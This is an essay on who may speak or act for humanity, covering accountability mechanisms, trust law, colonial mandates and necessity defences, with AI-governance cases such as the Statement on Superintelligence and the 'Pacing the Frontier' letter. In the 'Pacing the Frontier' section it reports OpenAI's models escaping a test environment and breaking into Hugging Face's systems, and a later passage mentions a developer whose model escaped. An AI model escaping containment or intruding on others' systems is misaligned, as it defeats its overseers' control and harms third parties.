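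### Seven ways to hold a movement to account

Both theorists need to explain how people can restrain a group they cannot vote out. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, list seven mechanisms that already operate between states, firms and campaign groups. They define accountability much as Bovens does, but stress that whoever judges an actor must have a recognised right to do so. That right belongs to the people the actor affects in one model, and to those who gave the actor its power in the other.

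A hypothetical movement against superintelligent AI might have a small paid office, a few rich donors and many unpaid supporters around the world. The seven mechanisms would apply to it roughly as follows.

| Mechanism | Who holds the movement to account | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | Its own leaders | Dismiss a press officer who invents a statistic, though they have little hold over volunteers |
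| Supervisory | An outside body that directs it | Usually nothing, because no such body set the movement up |
| Fiscal | Its large donors | Demand reports and stop the grants |
| Legal | Courts | Punish fraud or trespass, but not bad judgement |
| Market | Small donors, who can choose between campaigns | Give their money to a rival |
| Peer | Other campaigns and expert bodies | Correct its figures and refuse to work with it |
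| Public reputational | The press and the general public | Stop believing it |

These mechanisms can work. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, an installation Shell planned to sink, held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later had to admit its figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original estimate. Grant and Keohane treat that check as peer accountability and note that a group that raises too many false alarms loses its audience.

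People who already support or fund the movement hold the most effective sanctions in the table. A woman in a country with few doctors might have benefited from a medical AI that the movement delayed, but she has no grant or membership to withdraw. She can use the last mechanism in the table if a newspaper takes up her complaint. Grant and Keohane think this matters less for campaigners than for states, because campaigners have no coercive force and depend on their reputation, but that it becomes more serious as campaign groups grow stronger and their credibility survives their mistakes.

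Activists often describe the unilateral use of force as accountability, but Grant and Keohane's definition also excludes this, because the person who uses force has no recognised right to judge. Protesters who wreck a data centre to "hold the AI companies accountable" are therefore not holding them accountable under this definition, even if they later plead necessity in court. All seven mechanisms also work after the fact, so they may deter an irreversible act but, like ratification, cannot undo it.

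### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It concerns AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. *AISN 65*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reported that over 50,000 people had signed it. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

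The signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They do not say that they represent humanity, but their statement makes an implicit representative claim of the kind Montanaro describes, because a worldwide ban would bind everyone and the statement implies that people in general should have a say before anyone builds such a system. The fifty thousand signatories are about six in every million people alive, so their signatures show very little about what everyone else wants. Their range of politics is better evidence, since it suggests that the worry isn't confined to one party.

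Only governments could impose the ban, so the statement asks institutions to act and bypasses none of them. But it is lopsided in requiring public support to lift the ban and not to introduce it. The signatories could argue that a legislature can repeal a ban, whereas nobody may be able to undo superintelligence. That is a strong argument if they are right about the danger. Someone with an incurable disease might still reply that years of delay would be irreversible for them too.

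If she says so publicly, she is refusing the claim in Montanaro's sense. One refusal cannot defeat a claim about eight billion people, but it would count heavily against the claim if parliaments in several populous countries debated the ban and voted it down, or if fairly worded polls repeatedly found most people opposed. Silence isn't evidence either way, because a petition gives people no way to record a refusal. After a clear defeat, the signatories could still campaign, but they could no longer justifiably say that the public supported them, and they would have no right to enforce the ban themselves.

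### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI firms published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It came about a week after news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

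The employees who signed the open letter were a small part of their companies' workforces. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers that puts them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic, 3.3 percent of OpenAI and 1.9 percent of Google and its DeepMind laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. It says that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. But Gold, reporting for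 CNN, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. People who make a public claim cannot fully control what others think they asked for.

The letter makes claims about the needs of society, but its authorising constituency consists of AI employees and, through the endorsements, their employers. These firms already have considerable influence. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Under Montanaro's fifth condition, this influence is a reason for caution. However, the signatories know things about these systems that outsiders do not, and people rarely ask a government to prepare restraints on their own industry. Sceptics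 have suggested a profit motive, which is possible, since a coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading firms.

Rubenstein's second misuse of power, displacement, seems the greater risk here. OpenAI said it hoped to help develop the tools in work led by the US government, alongside other AI companies and the open-source community. If officials let the companies draft the rules, much as Congress let ENOUGH draft Section 1502, workers, patients and governments outside the United States may find the main choices already made. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, seems aware of the problem. He wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes, and that the public first needs much more information about what the companies are doing.

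Several groups could reject the letter. Congress could hold hearings and decline to support the effort, other governments could refuse to join it, and colleagues could publish a letter of their own. Thousands of colleagues did not sign, but that alone does not mean they disagree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has already rejected part of the letter. He welcomes the admission that society may need to buy time but thinks the letter badly understates the chance that AI will destroy civilisation. He disputes how the signatories describe everyone's situation and wants them to ask for more.

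### Speaking for people and deciding for them

A person needs very little authority to speak for humanity, beyond honesty and a willingness to hear replies, because speaking for others leaves the decision to someone else. Those who disagree can answer before anything happens, and the listener can refuse. The campaigners who wrote to state attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, for example, left the decision to officials who were free to ignore them. Such speech can even help people to act for themselves. *What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state?* argues that the power to frame a global problem is democratic when it lets the people affected see themselves as a group that can respond.

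Deciding for people means settling a matter whether or not they agree, which requires a right given by them or by institutions answerable to them. Montanaro's defence of self-appointed representatives does not cover this, because she describes them as actors who lack the coercive powers of a state and work mainly through publicity, advocacy and persuasion. The balloon founder can use her argument to defend his announcement that he speaks for future generations, but not to defend the launch.

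Some cases fall between advising and deciding. ENOUGH could advise Congress but could not pass a law itself. But when legislators hear from only one group and let it write the text, its advice comes close to being a decision. The harder it is for others to refuse a speaker's proposal, the more authority the speaker should need. A useful test is to ask who could still have stopped the proposal once it was made, and whether they had heard from anyone else.

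The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also build the systems they are worried about. An engineer among them needs no authority to refuse work on the next model, just as the engineer who would not load the balloons needed none. But if she secretly sabotages a training run to give the world six more months, she is deciding for everyone. The other signatories gave her no authority to do that, because they asked a government to help build the tools for slowing AI down and did not appoint anyone to use them.

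## What does a trustee owe, and who can enforce it?

On Montanaro's account, someone who speaks for humanity can be at most a trustee. The term suits founders and governments because trustees have freedom to act. But it comes from property law, where trustees also have duties, and somebody can sue if they break them.

### The private trust

Suppose a grandmother leaves £500,000 to her brother to hold for her two grandchildren until they grow up. She is the settlor, who creates the trust and writes its terms. Her brother is the trustee, who legally owns the money and may move it from shares to bonds without consulting anyone. The grandchildren are the beneficiaries, and he must use the money for their good.

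Utah Code's *Duties and Power of Trustee* (2025) sets out a typical modern list of a trustee's duties. The first is loyalty, which means running the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If the brother buys the trust's cottage, the grandchildren can usually have the sale undone unless they consented or the court or the terms of the trust allowed it. He must treat the two children impartially. He must act with reasonable care, skill and caution, and if the grandmother chose him because he claimed to be an expert investor, he must use that expertise. He must also keep records, hold the trust's property apart from his own, and send a yearly report to any beneficiary with a present stake who asks for one. A settlor can give a trustee "absolute" or "uncontrolled" discretion, but the trustee must still use it in good faith and for the purposes of the trust.

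English courts enforce loyalty strictly. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court heard an appeal from businessmen who had owed their firm a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally in another's interest, and had taken one of its business opportunities for themselves. They asked the court to let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without breaking the duty. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, said that such a profit belongs to the person owed the duty from the moment the fiduciary makes it, and that the rule is strict to deter people from giving in to temptation. The court can still allow the fiduciary something for his work and skill.

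Founders who call themselves trustees seldom offer to hand over their profits, but this rule would require it. If the balloon firm sold "cooling credits" to airlines while calling itself a trustee for future generations, the profits would belong to those generations.

### When nobody can sue

Ann Cracherode, an Englishwoman with no close relatives, died in 1802. Her will left about £30,000 for the Bishop of Durham to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Two of her cousins challenged it in court. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Sir William Grant held in 1804 that the trust was void, and Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, agreed on appeal the next year. The money went to her next of kin.

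A court could not have told whether the bishop was keeping to the trust, because almost any generous act would have fitted its terms, and no particular person was entitled to complain. This was a problem whether or not the bishop was honest. Grant said, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." He added that if nobody could control a person's power to give property away, that power would be ownership, not trust.

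"The benefit of humanity" is at least as vague as "benevolence and liberality". A judge would find it hard to rule that the balloon founder had broken such a trust, since he could sincerely say that launching, cancelling the launch or planting trees instead was good for humanity. If nobody can hold him to account for these choices, then by Grant's reasoning he owns the power to make them and does not hold it in trust.

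Charities are the exception. A famine relief fund, for example, has no particular beneficiary who can sue, because no hungry person has a right to any of the money. The American Law Institute's draft restatement of charity law, excerpted in The ALI Adviser, explains that common-law courts dealt with this problem by letting the attorney general represent the public. The power came from the English Crown's role as *parens patriae*, or parent of the country. Lord Eldon described it in *The Attorney-General, at The Relation of W Izard v Brown* (1818) as the king's duty to protect property devoted to charity, which his law officer carried out. "At the relation of" means that Izard, a private person, brought the complaint and the Attorney General lent his name to it.

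Under the Institute's draft, a state attorney general can investigate a charity, call witnesses and take it to court, but cannot make its decisions. Even a very broad purpose can be charitable if a court can supervise it. In *Morice*, Lord Eldon said he would have been inclined to uphold a gift of books for the "happiness of mankind", because the giver evidently meant the happiness that comes from religious and virtuous learning. No particular beneficiary can enforce OpenAI's declared duty to humanity, over which Elon Musk sued, and the same is true of any charitable purpose.

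The public enforcer, the Attorney General, is also a politician. When she held that office for England and Wales, Braverman (2021) wrote to a House of Lords committee, in *Charities Bill*, to defend its power to stop the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, from referring a question of law to a tribunal. She conceded that the public interest "is not easy to pin down" and that reasonable people disagree about it, but argued that an attorney general acts independently of party politics in these matters and answers to Parliament and the electorate for the decision. This gives the British public someone to complain to, but it would not help the monsoon farmers, who don't vote in Britain.

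Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court can consent to a change in a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, provided that the change benefits them. The trustee may propose the change but cannot consent for them, whereas the founder wants to propose a change and also consent to it on humanity's behalf.

Someone who starts to manage a trust without being appointed is called a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee by his own wrong. The law holds him liable as if he were a proper trustee, so he takes on the duties of the office without any right to it.

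### Locke and Burke

John Locke applied the idea of a trust to government in his *Second Treatise* of 1689. On his account, people leave the state of nature by forming a community, which then gives someone the power to make laws. That power is "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", chiefly protecting people's lives, liberty and property. The people keep a supreme power to remove or change the legislature if it acts against the trust. They are both settlor and beneficiary, whereas the grandchildren in a family trust had no part in setting it up.

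Locke asks who is to judge whether a ruler has broken the trust, and answers, "The people shall be judge," because a person who appoints a deputy must be able to dismiss him. If a ruler refuses to accept any judge on earth, Locke says the people may "appeal to heaven", meaning that they may fight. Fighting is a crude way to enforce a trust. Locke responds to the worry that this right would lead to frequent revolts by saying that people put up with a great deal, and revolt only after a long series of abuses.

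The founder might say that a regulator which takes two years over a warming planet has broken its trust. But in Locke's theory the forfeited power goes back to the people, who can set up a new legislature, and it does not pass to whoever noticed the breach. Locke also counts a ruler's bypass of the legislature among the breaches. A prince who puts his own will in place of the laws, or stops the legislature from meeting, has altered the government that the people set up. (Locke did allow rulers a "prerogative" to act without the law for the public good, which is an argument about emergencies.)

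Edmund Burke defended the trustee's freedom of judgement in a speech to the voters of Bristol on 3 November 1774. Henry Cruger, who had just been elected alongside him, had promised to follow the voters' instructions. Burke said that a representative owes voters his judgement as well as his industry, and that he betrays them "if he sacrifices it to your opinion." He pointed out that members of parliament decide after a debate, whereas voters who send instructions may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also held that a member should seek the good of the whole nation, even when it conflicts with Bristol's interests.

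People who want to rule as trustees like to quote this speech, but Burke gave it to voters who could dismiss him. He then used his own judgement, as he had said he would, and supported freer trade with Ireland, which Bristol's merchants opposed, and relief for Catholics, which was also unpopular there. When he stood again in 1780, he had so little support that he withdrew.

By 1783 the East India Company, a private trading company with chartered privileges, governed millions of people in India, and the people of Bengal could not dismiss it. That year Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's defenders replied that its charter was a right like any other. Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, whereas the Company's charter created power and established a monopoly. He argued that any power over other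 people is artificial and ought to be exercised for their benefit, so it is a trust, and "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". He added that a trust should end altogether if it strays far enough from its purpose.

Burke thought the Company should answer to Parliament because Parliament had granted its powers. Indians still had no part in enforcement. The Lords rejected the bill after George III let it be known that he opposed it. Burke then led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, a former governor-general of Bengal. In 1788 he accused Hastings in the name of the people of India and "in the name of human nature itself". Nobody in India had elected Burke, and he was claiming to speak for all mankind, but he made the claim in a court where Hastings could defend himself. The Lords acquitted Hastings after a seven-year trial.

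### A sacred trust of civilisation

The largest experiment in trusteeship over whole peoples began after the First World War, when the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* applied to territories whose inhabitants it described as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization" and made "advanced nations" their tutors on behalf of the League. Each of these nations, called a mandatory, held a mandate that the inhabitants had not given it. The Covenant made the wishes of former Ottoman communities a principal consideration in choosing their mandatory. In 1919 a congress in Damascus told an American inquiry that it rejected any French claim to Syria, but France still received the mandate.

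Article 22 provided some oversight. Each mandatory had to send the League's Council an annual report, which the Permanent Mandates Commission examined before advising the Council. The Commission also questioned officials from the mandatory governments in Geneva and accepted written petitions from inhabitants, who had to send them through the government they were complaining about. It did not inspect the territories or hear petitioners in person, and it could not overrule a mandatory.

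South West Africa, now Namibia, was the hardest test of the mandate system. Article 22 let South Africa, its mandatory, govern it as an "integral" part of South African territory. In 1922 South African forces, with aircraft, put down a revolt by the Bondelswarts, a Nama community, and killed about a hundred people. The Commission criticised the administration, but South Africa continued to govern the territory. The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that the mandate system mattered mainly because it made governments defend their rule in public. Having to do so constrained governments, but it gave little protection to people under bombardment.

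The League dissolved in 1946, and South Africa then argued that its duties to report had ended too. In a 1950 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the mandate still applied and that the United Nations was now responsible for its supervision. The Court described the mandate as created in the interest of the inhabitants "and of humanity in general". The opinion was not binding, and South Africa ignored it.

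Ethiopia and Liberia therefore sued South Africa in 1960. Both had belonged to the League, and the mandate allowed a League member to bring a dispute with South Africa to an international court. They argued that apartheid in the territory broke South Africa's duty to promote the well-being and social progress of the inhabitants. In 1962 the Court allowed the case to proceed, by eight votes to seven. In 1966 the Court, whose bench had changed, split seven to seven, and its president, Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claims.

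The majority did not say whether apartheid broke the trust. They held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter, in these steps:

1. Some clauses of the mandate gave benefits to League members themselves, such as the freedom of their missionaries to work in the territory. A member could sue over those.
2. The clauses on how South Africa treated the inhabitants were different. South Africa owed those duties to the League as an institution, and the Council supervised them.
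3. No single member had a right to enforce them while the League existed, and none acquired one when it dissolved.
4. The "sacred trust" was a moral ideal, which a court could enforce only so far as legal rules expressed it.
5. International law at the time gave states no general right to sue in the public interest.

The Court had some reason for caution, since governments with a grudge could also use a right to sue in humanity's name. But the decision meant that the inhabitants could not sue because only states can, and other states could not sue because they were not the inhabitants. The League could no longer act. South Africa had become a trustee that no beneficiary or court could hold to account, much the position Grant had refused to give the bishop. In August 1966, the month after the judgment, South African police and fighters from the independence movement SWAPO first clashed in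 a war that lasted more than twenty years.

The UN General Assembly declared the mandate at an end in October 1966, and the Security Council later asked the Court about the legal consequences. In its 1971 advisory opinion, the Court said by thirteen votes to two that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that South Africa had to leave. The mandate had no provision for revoking it, but the Court held that a serious breach by one party allows the other to end such an arrangement even without such a provision. It reminded states that "the injured entity is a people", who had to look to the international community for help. South Africa stayed for almost two more decades, and Namibia became independent in 1990.

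The right to sue has widened since 1966. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia proceed against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, although few of the victims had any tie to The Gambia. The Court reasoned that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in every other party's compliance. A state that has joined such a treaty can therefore sue another party without having been harmed itself, but states have not agreed on an equivalent treaty for most new technologies.

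### What states owe to outsiders

Some legal theorists now argue that every state is a trustee for people beyond its borders. McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, asks how far, if at all, a state must take account of how its internal decisions affect people outside it. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that sovereign states are also trustees of humanity at large. He compares a state today to the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower block, whose noise and leaks reach everyone else. People used to think of a sovereign state, he writes, as the owner of a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts.

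He draws modest duties from this. A government should consider foreigners' interests when its policies affect them, as Benvenisti had argued in 2011, even if no treaty requires it. It should also hear them and accommodate their interests where its own people would lose nothing. The balloon regulator would thus have to listen to the monsoon farmers. If the firm could protect their rain by launching from another site at the same price, the regulator should insist on it. These duties would not give the farmers a veto or their government a right to shoot down the balloons.

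The *Final Report Summary* of Benvenisti's research project, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, makes the stronger claim that the law already imposes such duties on states, often implicitly. The International Court of Justice later used his phrase in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which connected fairness between generations with the idea that present generations are "trustees of humanity". In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) reads the opinion as support for his theory, though he says it also develops the idea in ways he had not foreseen.

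Quoting the Court's phrase would not help a founder much, because if the present generation is the trustee, he shares the office with about eight billion other people. English law normally requires all the trustees of a private trust to agree before they act, and many American states require a majority. A trustee who acts alone because he finds the others slow commits a breach of trust.

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent reach similar duties by a different route in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They start from the Kantian idea that nobody is entitled to impose their will on another person. Yet states hold power over people who are vulnerable to it and mostly never agreed to it. Criddle and Fox-Decent compare this with a parent's power over a child, and argue that such power can be lawful only if the law entrusts it to someone who must use it on behalf of those under it. They explain the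 absolute bans on slavery, torture and genocide on the ground that these acts could never be a use of power on behalf of the people subject to it. They also argue that each state has duties to outsiders, including a duty not to send refugees back to persecution, because it holds its territory under a legal order meant for everyone.

Criddle applied the theory to armed rescue in a 2015 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* that discussed Benvenisti's idea. He argues that a state intervening abroad to stop atrocities may use force only for the benefit of the people it is rescuing, and that it must consult them and honour their preferences. This standard is stricter than requiring the intervention to do them good, because people who would rather not be rescued could refuse.

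Under the fiduciary theory, the founder's power over future generations, who are vulnerable to it, makes him their fiduciary even without their consent. This establishes what he owes them, but not the authority that Hobbes and Rousseau denied him. A man who finds a lost child has to look after her, but he does not gain the right to raise her. For Criddle and Fox-Decent, public law turns power over others into authority, and the founder has bypassed the public law that applied to him.

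### The objection from empire

Trusteeship has a bad history. In 1539 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria tentatively suggested that Spain might govern the peoples of the Americas as a guardian governs children, but only if it ruled for their good and not merely for Spanish profit. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers promised to watch over the survival of African peoples and improve their "moral and material well-being". The conference benefited King Leopold II of Belgium, who had presented his Congo venture as humanitarian and then ran the territory on forced labour. Millions probably died, though historians dispute the number. Leopold gave up the Congo in 1908 after a long campaign by journalists, missionaries and a British consul, none of whom the Congolese had elected.

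According to this objection, the abuse followed from the idea of wardship itself. Calling someone a ward implies that he cannot judge his own interests, so any protest he makes becomes further evidence that he needs a guardian. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti accepts that talk of humanity has too often been used to disguise colonial intervention. He replies that his version works in the opposite direction, letting foreigners be heard in a state's own decisions without permitting any state to interfere in another's.

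That is a good reply when the outsiders are weak, as the monsoon farmers are. It is less reassuring to a poor country whose foreign stakeholders are rich governments and mining companies, which can already make themselves heard. Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, told the United Nations in 2019 that it was a fallacy to call the Amazon the heritage of humankind. He had his own reasons for wanting less scrutiny there, but the suspicion he appealed to predates him and isn't foolish.

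Defenders of trusteeship can also say that empires called their rule a trust but left out the enforcement. The Congolese could not sue Leopold, and the Bondelswarts could not sue South Africa. This seems to me the stronger reply, but enforcement would have to cover when the trust ends as well as day-to-day conduct. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an English court let a man of twenty-one claim East India Company stock that a will had told the trustees to hold until he was twenty-five. He was an adult, and the property was wholly his, so he could end the trust himself. Under Article 22, the peoples in tutelage had no such right, and other governments decided whether they were ready to govern themselves.

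Nauru shows how much it matters who can enforce a trust. Australia, Britain and New Zealand held the small Pacific island as a League mandate and later as a United Nations trust territory, and they mined its phosphate for fertiliser at well below market prices. By independence in 1968, mining had stripped about a third of the island. Nauru could sue only once it was a state. It took Australia to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1992 the Court allowed most of the case to go ahead. Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars in 1993, about seventy years after the trust began.

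## When does an emergency justify setting aside a check?

The balloon founder's one remaining ground for launching without a permit is necessity. He can admit that nobody chose him or made him a trustee, but say that people were in danger and there was no time to ask. A plea of necessity ends when the danger passes, and most people would accept one from a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard.

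### Locke's prerogative

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke wanted rulers to have a power he called prerogative, which would let them do whatever they judged best for the public, "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argued that a legislature is not always sitting, may be too large and slow for a crisis, and cannot foresee everything when it writes a law. In his example, the law forbids anyone to pull down an innocent man's house, but when the house next door is burning, pulling his down may stop the fire.

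Locke thought people could usually tell whether a ruler was using prerogative for their good, and that they could limit it by passing laws. But if the ruler and the people disagreed about its use, and the legislature could meet only when the ruler chose, Locke saw "no judge on earth" between them, and the people were left with the appeal to heaven. He also warned that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse princes later claimed the same freedom as a right.

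The founder cannot claim prerogative, because he holds no office and his legislature foresaw flights like his, which is why it requires a permit. He is more like the neighbour who pulls down a house to stop a fire. Locke accepted that an act can break the law and still deserve "reward and pardon", and he wanted the ruler to be able to pardon it, but the neighbour has to ask for the pardon and the ruler can refuse.

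### Restoring a constitution or replacing it

Carl Schmitt, the jurist who distrusted appeals to humanity, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator is appointed under the existing constitution and uses emergency powers to restore normal conditions. A sovereign dictator rules after the old legal order has gone, to create a new one.

The early Roman dictators were commissarial, meaning that their power was delegated and had a time limit. Sulla took the office in 82 BC for an indefinite period, and Caesar's one-year term was eventually extended to life, so Schmitt thought they shared only the title with earlier dictators. His usual example of sovereign dictatorship is a national assembly that governs after a revolution while it writes a constitution. But he says a revolutionary party can also seize power in the name of the people's true will, promising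 to hold it only until the people can express that will freely. The party itself decides when they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sovereign dictator cannot claim formal authorisation because no procedure exists to give it.

Schmitt's distinction suggests asking anyone who claims an emergency what will be left of the check afterwards and who will decide when the emergency is over. If the founder launches once and then submits to the regulator, the permit system survives. But if he says that no national regulator should govern the climate and that he will keep flying until the planet is safe, he is replacing the permit system with his own judgment.

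The two kinds are hard to keep apart in practice. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore order, but parliament could demand that he stop. Schmitt noted in 1926 that parliament had still not passed the law meant to set detailed limits on this power. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties at the request of Hitler's government. The decree remained in force until the regime fell in 1945. Schmitt later defended Hitler's killings of political opponents.

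A legislature cannot foresee every crisis, but it can decide in advance who may declare an emergency, when the emergency powers expire and what remains forbidden. Schmitt believed that because nobody can foresee what a true emergency will require, law could not govern one, and he was only partly right.

### Breaking the law in the open

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, looked for a way to handle emergencies without letting them change the law. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the American government was setting up military tribunals and widening surveillance. One common approach to emergencies is to apply the constitution exactly as in normal times. Another is to stretch it, through new laws or generous interpretation, until it allows what the government wants to do. Gross worried that people get used to stretched laws, and that courts keep following the precedents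 after the danger has passed.

Gross proposes instead that an official who thinks the law must be broken should break it, admit doing so and give reasons. The public then decides whether to ratify the act or punish the official. For example, a legislature might pass an act of indemnity, or a jury might convict. The official cannot know the result in advance, and Gross sees this uncertainty as an advantage because it discourages officials from breaking the law. An official who still acts presumably thinks the danger is serious enough to risk prison.

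Gross quotes Abraham Lincoln, who in 1861, while Congress was not in session, allowed the army to hold people without bringing them before a judge. When Congress met, Lincoln asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted so that he would not violate that one. Congress authorised such detentions in 1863. The example is imperfect because Lincoln also argued that he had not broken the law.

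The founder could follow this model by announcing his launch and waiting for the police. But Gross designed it for public officials facing violent crises such as wars and terrorism, not natural disasters. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objected in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials who may step outside the law in a crisis are no longer really governed by it. Another problem is that the people who ratify an emergency measure are often not the people it hurt. A jury in the founder's city, for example, would not include any monsoon farmers.

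### The legal tests

Criminal courts use a narrower test. California's standard jury instruction on necessity (CALCRIM 3403) requires the defendant to show that each of six elements is more likely true than not. The balloon founder would fare as follows.

1. *He acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to himself or someone else.* Heat kills people, but he would have to show what this launch could prevent before the two-year review ended.
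2. *He had no adequate legal alternative.* He could have applied for the permit, asked for a faster review or gone to court over the delay.
3. *His acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.* This depends on the monsoon, which is what the regulator wanted to study.
4. *He actually believed that the act was necessary.* He is sincere, so he passes.
5. *A reasonable person would also have believed it.* The science is respectable but unsettled, and a reasonable person might well have waited.
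6. *He did not substantially contribute to the emergency.* He probably passes, unless he made his fortune in oil.

The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, adds that the defence is unavailable where the legislature has plainly ruled it out. A permit rule for stratospheric flights comes close to ruling it out, because the legislature has already decided who should weigh the benefits against the risks.

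States have a similar plea in international law, called necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of experts, set out its limits in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may not plead necessity for breaching an obligation unless its act is "the only way" to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

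Article 25 applies to states, so suppose that the firm's government launches the particles itself, in breach of a treaty with its neighbours.

| Element of Article 25 | How the commentary explains it | The launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only way | Other lawful means defeat the plea, even if they cost more or are less convenient. Working through international bodies counts as one of them. | Fails while talks, emissions cuts or a joint trial are still possible |
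| Grave and imminent peril | Evidence must establish the peril. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. | The government's best point, though it must show how bad the next few years would be |
| No serious harm to others' essential interests | The interest at stake must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting state's view. | Fails if the particles seriously damage the monsoon |
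| Obligation does not exclude the plea | The exclusion can be implicit, as when a treaty is meant for emergencies. | Depends on the treaty |
| No contribution to the peril | The contribution must be substantial, not "incidental or peripheral". | Fails if the country is a large emitter |

Britain's response to a real tanker accident comes much closer to passing the test. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After oil had already spilled into the sea and other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn what remained, and no state protested.

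Hungary's case was more like the founder's. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, but in 1989 it stopped work, arguing that the project threatened the environment. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. It still rejected Hungary's plea of necessity, finding that the dangers had not been sufficiently established in 1989 and were not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that negotiations were still going on. It also found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. The Court said that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions.

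### A danger of one's own making

The rule against invoking an emergency one helped create matters for AI developers who say they must build a dangerous technology because somebody else will. Elon Musk told a court in 2026 that he had helped found OpenAI because he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The judge pointed out that Musk, "despite these risks", was now building another company in the same field. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the winner-take-all struggle among AI companies was itself a threat to humanity.

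A developer needs no plea of necessity to build AI where doing so is lawful. It would need one if it skipped a legally required safety review on the ground that a less careful rival was about to finish first. A leading developer would have trouble describing its part in the race as incidental, because leading companies attract investment to the field and set a pace that others try to match.

The rule would be useless if it let a developer argue that its own contribution made no difference because the race would have happened anyway. If five companies are racing, each could make that argument by pointing to the other four, and none of them would count as having contributed to the race.

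There is a serious objection to barring people from invoking an emergency they caused. Someone who carelessly starts a forest fire may be the only person near enough to break into a shed for a hose, and it would be absurd to want her to leave the shed alone. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the criminal law scholar Paul Robinson argued that courts should judge the two acts separately. Under his approach, she may break into the shed but is still liable for starting the fire. A developer whose model had escaped could likewise be right to break a confidentiality rule to warn the public, even if its own haste had caused the escape. This argument does not justify skipping a review to keep racing, because that would add to the danger the developer cites as its excuse.

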